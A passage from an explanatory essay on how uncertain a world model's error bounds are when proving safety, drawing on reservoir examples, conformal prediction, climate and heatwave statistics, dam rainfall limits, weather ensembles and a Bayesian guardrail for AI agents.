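The tool divides the car's possible positions and speeds into about 250,000 small cells. It simulates one step of each of three actions from the centre of each cell, at least 1,000 times. The user must supply a limit on how much the result can change when the starting point changes. The tool uses this limit to expand each simulated result into a box that covers the results from every starting point in the cell. It then counts how many boxes lie entirely within a given cell and how many merely touch it. It uses a statistical formula to turn these two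 counts into lower and upper limits on the probability of landing in that cell.

This produces 32 million intervals, any of which could be wrong because of an unlucky sample. The tool keeps each interval's chance of error so small that, by the same reasoning as the 1 − *ne* bound, all of them are right at once with at least 99.9% confidence. The table shows the success rate that the proof guarantees for the car reaching the top, and the actual rate in 1,000 simulated runs.

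| Simulated steps per cell and action | Proved success rate | Success rate in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | at least 5.5% | 100% |
| 10,000 | at least 77.0% | 100% |
| 100,000 | at least 97.4% | 100% |

The car did equally well each time, so most of the difference comes from the width of the intervals. With 1,000 samples, an interval around 50% extends roughly 10 percentage points either way, and with 100,000 it extends about one point. The car needs many steps to reach the top, and the opponent can exploit the intervals at each step.

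This is a proof about a system whose equations the tool never used. Building the largest version took only 17 minutes on a laptop, but it needed about 75 billion simulated steps. The guarantee applies to the simulator. Badings and colleagues note that the method could use measurements from a real system instead, although collecting billions would rarely be practical. The proof also fails if the user sets too low a limit on how quickly results change.

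An earlier version of the method also needed a lot of data. In *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, Nazeri, Badings and colleagues (2025) used 200 million samples to design a controller for parking a simulated car in a small maze, with 95% confidence in the whole interval model. With the coarsest division of the maze, the worst case was so bad that the guarantee was empty.

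### Proofs without a time limit

All of these guarantees weaken as the horizon grows. *Barrier certificates* avoid this by proving that a system starting in a certain region never leaves it.

*Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) gives the condition for keeping a system inside a safe region when the model's predictions are off by a limited amount. The model predicts the next state as *f*(*x*, *u*), where *x* is the current state and *u* is the control action. The real next state is *f*(*x*, *u*) + *w*, where *w* is a disturbance no larger than a limit *w*max, such as wind, model error or anything else that moves the system away from the prediction. The condition is that for every state *x* in the region, some action *u* keeps the next state in the region for every allowed *w*. A barrier function marks the region with a score that is zero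 or more inside it and negative outside. The verifier needs to check only a single step, because if no step can leave the region, no series of steps can either.

Suppose the reservoir's gates can release up to 12 units a day. Each morning the controller measures the free room, then releases 5 units that day if there are at least 5 units of room and 12 if there are fewer. If daily inflow is at most 8 + *d*, a day that starts with at least 5 units of room uses up at most 3 + *d* of them, so the reservoir doesn't overflow as long as *d* is at most 2. On a day that starts with fewer than 5, the free room grows by at least 4 − *d*. The reservoir therefore never overflows if inflow stays at or below 10 units a day. The original plan overflowed on day 9 at an inflow of 10.

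The world model's ceiling is just as wrong as before, but the error no longer builds up, because the controller measures the level every morning and reacts to it. If the controller switches to the higher release at 7 units of free room instead of 5, it can tolerate an inflow of 12. Raising the threshold further would not let it tolerate more inflow, because the gates can't release more than 12. If the gauge can be wrong by one unit, the threshold has to be one unit higher.

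For systems that change continuously, *Latent Safety Filters* (2026) gives the necessary margin as

*L*γ/α

*L* is how steeply the safety score can change from one state to another, and γ is the largest error in the model's predicted rate of change (not the discount factor from before). α sets how strongly the controller must push the score back up when it drops below zero. Model error can lower the score at a rate of at most *L*γ, while the controller's correction gets stronger the further the score falls. The two balance when the score is *L*γ/α below zero, so the real system's score can fall that far but no further. Engineers should therefore set the zero level at least this far from real danger.

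*Learning to Nudge* (2026), a paper on robots that push through clutter, uses a similar rule, with a margin proportional to the error. But these rules only cover errors in predicting how the system moves. *Latent Safety Filters* studies models that compress their observations. If the compression makes a dangerous state look the same as a safe one, the certificate may not carry over to the real system.

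Verifiers can check some of these conditions even for neural networks. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) presents a theorem giving conditions under which a system stays inside a region despite bounded disturbances, and shows how an existing verification tool can check those conditions directly.

### What the margin costs

Every allowance for error rules out some actions that would have been fine. If the reservoir's operators want a fixed release for the next ten days, it must be at least 4 + *d* units a day for the proof to succeed. Each extra unit of tolerated error therefore requires them to release ten more units of water over that period, which the town might have used in a drought. If *d* is more than 8, no plan passes, because the release would have to exceed the gates' limit of 12.

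Suppose a warehouse robot needs two seconds and one metre to stop. If people in the warehouse never move faster than 1.5 metres a second, the robot can safely drive whenever nobody is within 4 metres. If the model also allows for people running at 5 metres a second, that distance grows to 11 metres. In a busy warehouse somebody is almost always that close, so the verifier can almost never approve anything except standing still, which is safe but makes the robot useless.

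Doing nothing isn't always safe, either. Closing the reservoir's gates and waiting would fill it. If the margin is so wide that the verifier rejects every plan, somebody still has to set the gates without a proof.

A very wide margin can even make the controller worse. In one of Badings and colleagues' tests, the controller had to bring a pendulum close to upright despite random disturbances. With 1,000 samples per cell and action, the proved success rate was zero, and the controller succeeded in only 10.8% of simulations. With 10,000 samples, the proved rate was still zero, but the success rate in simulation rose to 96.7%. With 100,000, the proved rate was 62.2% and the controller succeeded in every simulation. The controller probably did badly with few samples because, when every action could end in failure in the worst case, the tool has no good basis for choosing between them.

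Some of the reduction in the provable success rate comes from crude calculation and is avoidable. Badings and colleagues also tried limiting the probability of landing anywhere in a *group* of cells, which narrows the range of possible probabilities the proof must cover. For one temperature controller, this raised the proved success rate from zero to 73.8% with the same number of samples per cell and action.

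Barrier certificates can be wasteful in a similar way. In *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) explain that many methods subtract a fixed allowance for the worst disturbance, and so certify only part of the region that a good controller could keep safe. The researchers instead trained a controller against an opponent that learned to choose the most harmful disturbances. On a simulated four-legged robot, the resulting safety filter prevented failure in all 50 trials. The robot stayed safe in 38% of trials with a filter that intervenes only when it has to, and in 16% with no filter. However, their theorem is about the exact safety function, and the robot used a neural network's approximation of it, so the robot gained freedom of movement without a proof that it would stay safe. Fifty successes in a row are compatible with a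 failure rate of up to about 6%.

Another option is to start with a wide margin and narrow it during operation. *Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a controller that keeps estimating the disturbance, so the range it must allow for narrows over time. The rest of the lost performance comes from the error bound itself, and better calculation can't recover it. Keeping more water in the reservoir, or letting the robot move more often, requires good grounds for a smaller bound.

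## Can the size of the model error be known in advance?

A weather service can measure how wrong its forecasts usually are by comparing them with the weather that followed. A model that issues a forecast every six hours allows about 7,300 such comparisons in five years. Nobody can measure the error of a climate projection for 2100 this way. Thompson and Smith (2019), in *Escape from model-land*, call these weather-like and climate-like tasks, and argue that a model needs a different kind of support in each.

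In a weather-like task, people use the same model to make many forecasts and soon see the outcomes, as when traders predict the price of oil. In a climate-like task, they see the outcome only once, or too late to help, or after the system has changed so much that they are using a different model. One of Thompson and Smith's examples of a climate-like task is scientists' calculation of whether a nuclear bomb would ignite the Earth's atmosphere.

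*Model-land* is their name for the imaginary world in which the model's assumptions all hold. If 5% of the model runs end in a flood, then in model-land the chance of a flood is 5%. A "Big Surprise", an important event that the model can't produce, can't happen in model-land. Many central banks, for instance, used economic models without a financial sector, and a banking collapse like that of 2007–8 may well have been impossible in those models.

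A proof about a world model is also a result in model-land, and it applies to the real river or warehouse only if someone has a true bound on the model's error. Thompson and Smith describe two ways to get out of model-land. The first is to test the model repeatedly on cases it has not seen, which shows how large its errors are and when its forecasts stop being useful. Today's weather models can run a year ahead, but their forecast for a particular day next year contains less information than a list of past temperatures for that date.

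The second way to estimate model error in advance, for climate-like tasks, is expert judgement about how the model relates to reality. In 2013 the IPCC took a range for global temperature in 2100 that covered the central 90% of the climate models' results, and judged that the real temperature had only about a two-thirds chance of falling inside it. That raised the chance of a result outside the range from 10% to about 33%, a bigger change than many years of refining the models had made. No calculation produced the two-thirds figure, and other experts might have chosen a different one.

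Proposals for guaranteed safe AI include tasks that allow frequent checks of the world model and tasks that allow very few. A warehouse robot that predicts its own movements every second can check its model thousands of times a day. The climate agent that Dalrymple and colleagues imagine would have only one planet to observe and would wait decades for the results. Even the robot's checks only partly establish the size of its model error, because a safety specification is mostly about rare events such as collisions, and a well-run warehouse has few of those to learn from.

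### Turning past errors into a margin

*Conformal prediction* turns a record of errors into a margin without assuming that the model is correct. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out the theory in *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (2005). Suppose the reservoir's operators have a model that predicts the next day's inflow. The most common version of the method then has five steps:

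1. Finish building the model, then collect *n* days of records that played no part in building it.
2. For each day, subtract the predicted inflow from the real one.
3. Sort these errors from smallest to largest.
4. Choose an acceptable miss rate α, and find the error in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
5. Add that error to every new prediction and use the result as the ceiling.

With 99 days and a miss rate of 10%, the operators need the error in position 90. If that error is 0.7 units and the model predicts an inflow of 5.2 for tomorrow, the ceiling is 5.9. The method guarantees that

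P(real inflow ≤ ceiling) ≥ 1 − α

The proof assumes that tomorrow is the same sort of day as the other 99. Tomorrow's error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The proof doesn't depend on the quality of the model. A bad model has larger errors, so it gets a larger margin.

The guarantee requires the old cases and the new one to be *exchangeable*, meaning that they were equally likely to occur in any order. Daily inflows aren't exchangeable, because wet days come in runs. The operators could use only days that are far apart, but they would have fewer of them. They would also have to assume that the climate upstream isn't changing and that nobody builds a dam there. Rina Foygel Barber, Emmanuel Candès and colleagues proved in 2023 that the coverage falls only slightly if the cases are nearly exchangeable.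 But the size of the fall depends on how much the future differs from the past, and the operators can't learn that from past errors.

Even with perfect exchangeability, guaranteeing a low miss rate requires many recorded cases. A miss rate of 1% requires at least 99, and with exactly 99 the margin is the largest error on record. A rate of 0.1% requires at least 999. With fewer cases than the required minimum, the position in step 4 is beyond the end of the list, and the method can only give an infinite margin.

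The coverage is also an average over all days. A model that is right on every ordinary day and wrong in every flood can have 99% coverage if floods are rare enough, which is no use for preventing an overflow. The operators could calculate a separate margin from flood days only, but they may have few of them. And the guarantee covers one day at a time. For a ten-day plan, they would have to treat each ten-day period as a single case and record its worst error, which leaves them with a tenth as many cases.

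### Adding the error to the equation

A more ambitious approach is to estimate how the model's error depends on conditions. Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed the standard way to do this in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001). In a slightly simplified form, their equation is

*z* = η(*x*, θ) + δ(*x*) + ε

Here *z* is an observation, *x* describes the conditions, η(*x*, θ) is the model's output when its parameters have their best values θ, and ε is the measurement error. The new part, the *discrepancy term* δ(*x*), is the gap between the model's best output and reality.

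Without δ, fitting the model to data pushes the parameters towards values that compensate for structural error. Kennedy and O'Hagan treat δ as an unknown curve and describe it with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves that specifies how large they tend to be and how quickly they vary. Observations then narrow down which curves are plausible.

The data determine only the sum of η and δ. Suppose the reservoir model assumes that a fixed share of the rain reaches the reservoir, but the share actually grows as the ground gets wetter. The table gives invented figures for three days on record and for a storm with more rain than any of them. One unit of water is a millimetre of rain over the whole area that drains into the reservoir.

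| Rain (mm) | Real inflow | Model with a share of 20% | Discrepancy | Model with a share of 26% | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 2.0 | +0.2 | 2.6 | −0.4 |
| 20 | 4.8 | 4.0 | +0.8 | 5.2 | −0.4 |
| 30 | 7.8 | 6.0 | +1.8 | 7.8 | 0 |
| 60 | 19.2 | 12.0 | unknown | 15.6 | unknown |

Both versions match the three recorded days perfectly once we add the discrepancy, but they predict different inflows for the storm. A Gaussian process centred on zero, which is a common choice, drifts back towards zero away from the data. The best predictions for the storm would therefore be about 12 and 15.6 units, while the real inflow is 19.2. The method's uncertainty range might be wide enough to include 19.2, but this far from the data, its width depends mostly on the modeller's initial assumptions about δ.

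*Learning about Physical Parameters* (2014), by Jenný Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan, demonstrates the same problem with a simulated machine. The model assumes that output is proportional to effort, but the "real" machine loses some output to friction. When they fitted the model without a discrepancy term, they got the wrong efficiency, and more data only narrowed the uncertainty around the wrong value. A generic discrepancy term corrected predictions inside the range of the data, but it did not recover the true efficiency or make predictions outside that range reliable. To recover the efficiency, they had to add knowledge about the error, for instance that the loss is zero at zero effort and grows with effort.

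Similar knowledge would help at the reservoir. If a hydrologist is sure that wetter ground passes on a growing share of the rain, inflow must rise faster and faster as rainfall increases. It rose by 3 units between 20 and 30 mm of rain, so it must rise by at least another 9 between 30 and 60 mm, to 16.8 or more. This rules out both of the earlier predictions. The hydrologist could also set an upper limit of 60 units, because without snowmelt no more water can run off than falls. That limit is sound but far too high to be useful, since the gates can release only 12 units a day.

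Thompson and Smith are harsher. They count calculating the size of the discrepancy among the "castles in the air" that people build in climate-like tasks by assuming a perfect model. This seems unfair to Kennedy and O'Hagan, who introduced the discrepancy term δ because models are imperfect, but the criticism does apply to anyone who then treats the model plus δ as perfect. The combination is another model, and someone has to justify its assumptions too.

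### The UK's climate projections

The UK's 2009 climate projections, UKCP09, used a discrepancy term. They gave planners probabilities for changes in temperature and rainfall in 25 km squares up to the end of the century. The Met Office ran its own climate model with many parameter values and used observations to weight the versions. This allowed for parameter error but not structural error, so the team added the discrepancy term.

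They couldn't compare the Met Office model with the climate of the 2080s, so they used twelve climate models from other centres in place of the real world. For each one, they looked for the parameter values that made the Met Office model resemble it most closely, then measured the difference that remained. They calculated an average discrepancy and a spread from the twelve sets of differences.

Roman Frigg, Leonard Smith and David Stainforth criticised this in *An Assessment of the Foundational Assumptions in High-Resolution Climate Projections* (2015). The method assumes that climate models differ from each other about as much as they differ from reality, but an error that all the models share doesn't show up in the differences between them. They also saw little reason to expect statistical processing to correct for such errors in a future climate unlike the one scientists have observed,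 and they doubted that anyone could yet give trustworthy probabilities in such detail up to 2100.

The Met Office team had stated the assumption openly and acknowledged that errors common to all models would be missing. They presented the probabilities as a measure of how strongly the available evidence supports each outcome, and tested how much different choices in the method changed the results. The Met Office kept a similar approach for the probabilities in its 2018 projections. Winsberg and Goodwin's point that climate projections concern long-run averages also partly supports UKCP09, though it supports the ten-year averages more than the daily weather series.

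A planner is probably better off with this discrepancy term than without one, because twelve other models are evidence that the first could be wrong by a certain amount. But they give only a rough lower bound on the error, and a verifier needs an upper bound. This problem remains even if the probabilities are the best available. As Thompson and Smith point out, a misleading forecast can be worse than none, and it can be useful to tell a decision-maker to rely on something else.

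### A heatwave above the limit

Statisticians can also skip the physical model and estimate an upper limit directly from records. A heatwave in June 2021 tested such limits in the northwestern United States and western Canada, and killed an estimated 619 people in British Columbia. *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heatwave on the Pacific Coast*, by Philip, Kew and colleagues, averages each day's highest temperature over an area that includes Seattle, Portland and Vancouver, then takes the hottest day of each year. The highest value from 1950 to 2020 was 34.0°C, and the value for 2021 was 39.7°C.

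The usual tool for such data is the generalised extreme value distribution, which describes the largest value in each year with three numbers. The location μ is roughly the centre of the distribution, the scale σ measures its spread, and the shape ξ determines how quickly the probabilities fall off at the top. If ξ is negative, the distribution has an upper limit at

μ + σ/|ξ|

Philip and colleagues fitted this distribution to the data up to 2020, letting μ rise with global temperature. The fitted distribution described those years very well and gave an upper limit of 35.5 ± 1.3°C. The heatwave exceeded that limit by 4.2°C, more than three times the stated uncertainty.

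The formula helps explain how a good fit can give such a bad limit. In this fit ξ was about −0.4. If σ is 1.7°C, the limit is about 4°C above μ, but if ξ is −0.2, it is 8.5°C above. Most years are nowhere near the limit, so 71 years of data say little about which value is right. The team tried three ways of fitting the distribution:

| Data used | How often such a heatwave should occur in today's climate |
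|---|---|
| Up to 2020 | Never |
| Up to 2020, rejecting every fit with a limit below 39.7°C | Less than once in 10,000 years |
| Up to and including 2021 | About once in 1,000 years |

They were not fully satisfied with any of these and used the third with reservations. Its 95% confidence range starts at 100 years, so the estimate could easily be off by a factor of several.

 Its 95% confidence range starts at 100 years, so the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of several.

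In *Anthropogenic Contributions to the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave*, Bercos-Hickey, O'Brien and Wehner (2022) repeated the analysis for individual weather stations and found that temperatures at most of them had exceeded the estimated limits. Adding 2021 to the data raised the limits enough to include the heatwave, but the distribution then no longer fitted the other years. They concluded that the heatwave came from a different distribution than earlier hot days. A stationary area of high pressure had coincided with an unusual stream of moist air from the Pacific and with severe drought on the ground. If they are right, 2021 and the earlier years were not exchangeable, and ranking past years could not have produced a valid limit.

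*When record breaking heat waves should not surprise* instead fits a distribution with a heavy upper tail to temperatures in Portland, and estimates that such heat should return every 300 to 1,000 years. On this view, the event was rare but possible, and the mistake was to assume a limit so close to the record. One heatwave can't settle the dispute, but a verifier that had used 35.5°C as an upper limit would have been wrong either way. Weather forecasters, who could check their models every day, predicted the extreme heat several days ahead.

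Better statistical methods can reduce the problem. *Data-driven upper bounds and event attribution for unprecedented heatwaves* (Risser, 2024) tested estimated upper limits on temperature against about 1,540 exceptionally hot readings withheld from the records of 7,992 stations around the world. With the usual method, which treats each station separately, the withheld reading was very likely within the limit in only 16.2% of cases. Adding more information about the climate, still one station at a time, lowered this to 11.8%. A method that also used data from neighbouring stations raised it to 85.7%.

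The usual method scored best on the data used for fitting and worst on the withheld readings, so anyone who chose a method by its fit to ordinary years would have chosen the wrong one. For about one case in seven, even the best method gave no limit that very likely contained it. The test also has fewer independent readings than the total suggests, because more than a third of the extreme readings came from 1934, 1936 and 1954, when the same hot summers affected many stations at once.

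### Does physics give a firmer limit?

A limit based on physics doesn't need a long record of extreme heat. *An upper bound for extreme temperatures over midlatitude land* (Zhang and Boos, 2023) proposes one based on how hot air rises. As the ground heats the air above it, the air becomes light enough to rise far into the atmosphere, and this overturning cools the surface. The limit therefore depends on the height of the ground and the temperature of the air several kilometres up.

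Nicolas and Hotz (2026) argue in *Dry and moist convective upper bounds for near-surface temperatures* that the original formula set the limit too high for very dry air. Rising dry air cools by almost 10°C per kilometre, so if the air about 5.8 km up is at −8°C, surface air at sea level should start to rise that far once it reaches roughly 50°C. Zhang and Boos have defended their higher limit under a different assumption about the upper air.

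Yet real temperatures sometimes exceed the corrected limit, in roughly 0.6% of the summer data for northern midlatitude land. On one July day near Elko, Nevada, the temperature was about 4°C above the limit given by the simpler version of the formula. The theory relies on the surface having little effect on the air at the reference height, but over hot deserts the layer of air that the ground stirs up can reach that height. A thin layer next to the ground can also be hotter than the theory allows. So a physical limit also depends on assumptions. Its advantage is that Nicolas and Hotz could identify which assumption had failed and in what kind of place, whereas there was no way to tell from the statistical limit for the Pacific Northwest where it would fail.

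### The most rain that can fall

Dam engineers have relied for more than 75 years on an upper limit for rainfall called *probable maximum precipitation*. The official US definition was the greatest depth of rain "physically possible" at a given place, over a given area and length of time. Engineers have used this limit to design nuclear power plants and many of the more than 16,000 US dams whose failure would probably kill people.

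The National Academies' *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024) describes how engineers calculate probable maximum precipitation. They begin with a catalogue of extreme storms. For each storm, they decide where else it could have happened and move it there on paper. They then scale up the rain to allow for moister air. If a storm dropped 300 mm from air that held 50 mm of water, and the air at the new location could hold 60 mm, they multiply the rain by 60/50 to get 360 mm. In mountains, they also adjust for the terrain.

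Each step needs a judgement that the data don't settle. A 1942 storm dropped 780 mm of rain on Smethport, Pennsylvania, in four and a half hours, as measured with a mason jar. Estimates for much of the eastern United States depend heavily on where else engineers think that storm could have occurred. Studies have not confirmed the scaling step's assumption that rainfall increases in proportion to the moisture in the air.

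The storm catalogue is incomplete. The National Academies explain that investigators tended to study a storm if it had killed people or wrecked a railway, and that they studied fewer storms once the government stopped building large dams. Storms over empty country often went unrecorded. Since nobody knows what is missing, nobody can calculate a meaningful uncertainty for the resulting estimates. The National Academies quote earlier guidance that there is "no objective way of assessing the accuracy" of these estimates.

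Some storms have exceeded the supposed maximum. The committee also found no convincing physical or statistical argument that rainfall has an upper limit. In 2024 it recommended redefining probable maximum precipitation as a depth of rain with "an extremely low annual probability of being exceeded" in a specified climate period. Specifying the period allows the figure to change as the world warms. In verification terms, the committee replaced a claim that the depth can't be exceeded with an upper limit on the probability that it will be.

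The National Academies leave the choice of probability to government agencies and dam-safety officials. Existing estimates seem to correspond to a probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million a year. The National Academies calculate that if every high-hazard dam had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing catastrophically each year, about two would fail annually, which the public would probably not accept.

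Measuring such a small probability is harder still, because rainfall records cover decades or at most a century or two. In the long term, the committee plans to simulate enough years of weather with detailed climate models to count the extreme storms directly. It expects this to be possible within a decade, but warns that finer detail alone won't make the models good enough, because their storms will still depend on parameterizations of cloud droplets and turbulence. The new limit will therefore need its own evidence about model error, and the committee proposes a separate project to test the models against radar records and past storms before anyone relies on them.

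### Evidence for a limit that comes from data

Even if everything in the records falls within a world model, the model may not be a sound over-approximation. If inflow has not exceeded the model's ceiling in *n* independent years, we can be 95% confident that the yearly chance of exceeding it is at most about 3/*n*. Forty years of river records would therefore support a bound of about 7.5% a year. A bound of 1 in 10,000 would require about 30,000 years of records.

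Records from other places can stand in for some of the missing years, as in Risser's study and the storm catalogue. The engineer then has to show that the places are comparable, and to count a storm that hit fifty gauges as one storm. It also matters why a record has gaps. A gap unrelated to the weather only shortens the record, but if floods tend to wash gauges away, the record will be missing flood days, which matter most.

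The engineer should choose the method before looking at the test cases, and those cases should be as extreme as the conditions the proof has to cover. A good fit to ordinary years is very weak evidence about extreme ones, as the 2021 heatwave showed. If two reasonable methods give limits of 8 and 14 units, the verifier should not use 8 unless there is a good reason to reject the method that gives 14. The engineer also needs some account of what causes the extremes, because this is the only way to judge whether a new combination of causes could produce a larger one.

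All this can justify a statement such as "inflow exceeds 12 units in at most 1% of years, provided the climate upstream stays much the same". A verifier can use that to put an upper limit on the probability of an overflow. But the statement doesn't make the model sound, because the river could still behave in ways that aren't in the records.

For soundness, the engineer needs a reason why inflow *can't* be higher. The total amount of rain limits inflow, but that limit is too high to use. The gate upstream that diverts everything above 8 units would set a lower one. Engineers can test the gate by sending it far more water than the river normally brings, instead of waiting a thousand years for a large enough storm.

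## Does checking against many models instead of one solve the problem?

If one world model may be wrong, a verifier could check each plan against many. Weather forecasters started doing something similar in the 1980s. They run an ensemble of forecasts, using one model or several, and treat the spread among them as a measure of uncertainty. This works if the forecasts differ from each other about as much as they differ from the weather that follows, but they have usually differed too little.

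### Forecasts that agreed too well

In October 1987, forecasters failed to predict a violent storm that hit southern England. Palmer explains in *The ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System* (2018) that on some days a tiny error in the starting state grows very quickly, so a better model would not have prevented all such failures. An ensemble could have warned that a storm was possible. Palmer helped build the ensemble that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) put into service in late 1992.

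Forecasters test an ensemble by comparing its spread (how far the runs typically lie from their own average) with its error (how far that average lies from the real weather) over many forecasts. The two match in a reliable ensemble. If the error is larger, the ensemble is overconfident.

Early ensembles were overconfident partly because the models smooth out small-scale motion far more than the real atmosphere does. When a colleague of Palmer's added random noise to the starting states, the noise died away instead of growing. Palmer and others therefore searched for the small disturbances that would grow fastest over the next two days, and added those to the starting states instead. The spread of the forecasts was still far too small in the tropics by day 3, and somewhat too small elsewhere by day 7. Larger disturbances could have corrected the spread at day 7, but would have made it too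 wide in the first few days.

Every run still used the same model. If a cloud formula heated the air too little, it did so in all of them, so no choice of starting states could reveal the error.

One remedy is to give each run different parameter values. Palmer thought this was clearly inadequate. He had helped write a parameterization of how mountains create waves that slow the wind. It relied on the simplest linear theory of waves, and changing its parameters could not represent what that theory leaves out. The review *Stochastic Parameterization* (2015) also finds that varying the parameters usually improves an ensemble but cannot supply all the missing spread.

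ECMWF instead made the output of the parameterizations random. At each time step, the formulas for clouds, radiation, turbulence and other processes give a total change in the temperature, humidity and wind of each box. The scheme multiplies that total by 1 + *r*, where *r* is a random number. If the formulas would warm a box by 2°C over some period, one run might warm it by 1.4°C and another by 2.6°C. *Constraining stochastic parametrisation schemes using high-resolution simulations* (2019) explains that the scheme uses the same *r* for every variable to keep the changes physically consistent. It also explains that *r* varies slowly over space and time because the error comes from how processes smaller than a box are organized, which the model leaves out.

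Palmer reports that this improved probability forecasts in the tropics by the equivalent of about four days. According to *Stochastic Climate Theory and Modelling* (2014), the gain came mostly from the wider spread. So forecasters could allow for the error in the cloud formulas without finding it, as long as they knew roughly how large it was. They could learn that by comparing forecasts with the weather every day.

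The ensembles do worse at longer range, where there are fewer chances to compare forecasts with outcomes. Palmer describes many forecasts of seasonal rainfall as far from reliable. *SimCast-S2S* (2026) tested a machine-learned model of rainfall some weeks ahead alongside ECMWF's own ensemble, and both underestimated the probability of extreme outcomes. In both, a wider spread still went with a larger error, so the spread helped to show which forecasts were doubtful. That is useful for someone planning a harvest, but a verifier that has to show that a flood has less than a 1% chance needs accurate probabilities for those extremes.

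### How many models are there really?

Climate models from different centres can share errors. In *On the Number of Effective Climate Models* (2010), Pennell and Reichler compared 24 models from the third round of CMIP, the international comparison project. They mapped each model's errors in 35 quantities, such as rainfall and surface temperature, and calculated how similar the maps were. For rainfall, every model's errors had a correlation of at least 52% with the average error pattern.

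They then asked how many *independent* models would carry the same information. If every pair of models has errors with correlation ρ, one of their two methods reduces to

effective number = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ²)

With 24 models and a correlation of 50%, this gives about 3.6. Applied to the real maps, the method gave between three and four. When the researchers first removed the error pattern common to all the models, their two methods gave 7.5 and 9. The estimate of three to four is more relevant to safety, because comparing models with one another cannot reveal an error they all share.

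Averaging many models does not remove an error they all share. Suppose each of 24 models has a typical error of 5 units, which combines a shared error of 3 with an independent error of 4 (3² + 4² = 5²). Averaging reduces the independent part to 4/√24, or about 0.8, but the shared part stays at 3, so the average has a typical error of about 3.1. Estimating that error from how much the models disagree would give only 0.8, because a shared error doesn't make them disagree. Adding more models of the same kind would not bring the error below 3.

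Some of the similarity comes from shared code. Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2022), in *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, traced the ancestry of 167 models, 114 of which had taken part in CMIP. Centres often copy another centre's model, change parts of it and rename it, so a user may think the two models are unrelated. The version Kuma published in 2023 as *Climate Model Code Genealogy* sorts the models into 12 main families, and members of the same family often respond to greenhouse gases in similar ways.

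But Pennell and Reichler found similarities across all the models, including those with no known code in common. Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues point out in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* (2019) that research groups also share literature, ideas about how to represent processes, and evaluation data. Two teams that write separate programs from the same textbook can make the same mistake. *How different are deterministic physics suites when coupled to fixed model dynamics* (2026) reports that rainfall still varies too little between models with coarse grids.

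Researchers can reduce the influence of near-copies by weighting. For a US national climate assessment, Sanderson, Wehner and Knutti (2017), in *Skill and independence weighting for multi-model assessments*, measured the distance *d* between the outputs of each pair of models and turned it into a similarity score:

*S* = exp(−(*d*/*D*)²)

*D* sets how close two models must be to count as similar. A model's independence weight is 1 / (1 + the sum of its similarity scores with all the other models). Two identical models have a similarity score of 1 with each other, so each gets a weight of one half and together they count as one. Sanderson and colleagues combined this weight with one for skill. The combined weights had a moderate effect on projected temperature and rainfall, partly because the two kinds of weight worked against each other.

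Each way of weighting can go wrong. Kuma and colleagues note that two models may give similar results because both are close to the truth, and that many centres may have copied a model because it was good. Giving more weight to models that match past observations can favour those whose errors happen to cancel. Annan and a co-author (2017) argue that researchers should first define what they mean by independence, which they have rarely done.

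Weighting also can't supply the right process if every model lacks it, because it only changes how much each existing model counts. *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations* (2017) therefore adds a discrepancy term for the gap between the climate and a representative model. As with UKCP09, disagreement between the models can't show how large that gap is.

Instead of averaging its models, a verifier can require a plan to be safe in every one. Suppose 23 models of the reservoir limit the inflow to 8 units a day and one allows 10. That one model would barely change an average, but it is enough to make a strict verifier reject the ten-day plan that overflowed on day 9. Requiring safety in every model protects against any error that at least one model avoids. But if all 24 assume that the outlet never clogs, their agreement is no evidence about clogging.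 And if a single absurd model is enough to reject a plan, the verifier will approve very little, so somebody has to decide which models are plausible enough to include.

### The most cautious plausible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes judging an action's risk against many theories of the world. It assumes that one of the theories is right, though nobody knows which. Because a majority vote could overrule the right theory, the proposal relies on whichever theory predicts the most harm, and the real risk can't be higher than that prediction. To keep far-fetched theories from blocking every action, it considers only those that still fit the evidence reasonably well.

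A theory here is a probabilistic world model. Each starts with a *prior* weight, its probability before any data. Bayes' rule then gives its *posterior* weight:

posterior weight of a theory ∝ prior weight × probability of the data according to that theory

The paper's simpler result assumes observations are independent and come from a fixed distribution. For each proposed action, the guardrail picks the theory with the highest product of posterior weight and predicted probability of harm. After enough data, this cautious theory never understates the true probability of harm. The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough.

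An agent that learns as it acts changes what it observes, so its data don't meet that assumption. The more general result ranks the theories by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. The table gives an invented example for one action.

| Posterior weight | Predicted chance of harm | Share of the weight down to this rank |
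|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.5% | 100% |
| 30% | 1% | 33% |
| 9% | 4% | 9% |
| 0.9% | 30% | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 0.1% |

With α = 5%, the guardrail keeps the top three theories, and its upper bound on the chance of harm is 4%. The bound rises to 30% with α = 0.5% and to 90% with α = 0.05%. The average chance of harm over all five theories, weighted by their posteriors, is 1.3%.

The theorem covers every time step and every possible action at once. If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

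P(harm | true theory, data, action) ≤ max over kept theories *i* of P(harm | theory *i*, data, action)

The proof uses a fact about Bayesian updating. Data can count against the true theory for a while by chance, but the probability that the theory's posterior weight ever falls below δ times its prior weight is at most δ. Unless that happens, the true theory stays on the list, and the highest prediction on the list is at least as high as the true theory's.

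Suppose the true theory has a prior weight of 1 in 1,000, and the engineers accept a 5% chance that the guarantee fails. Then α must be below 0.005%. The engineers also need a lower bound on the true theory's prior weight, even though they don't know which theory is true.

### Ten levers, one of which may explode

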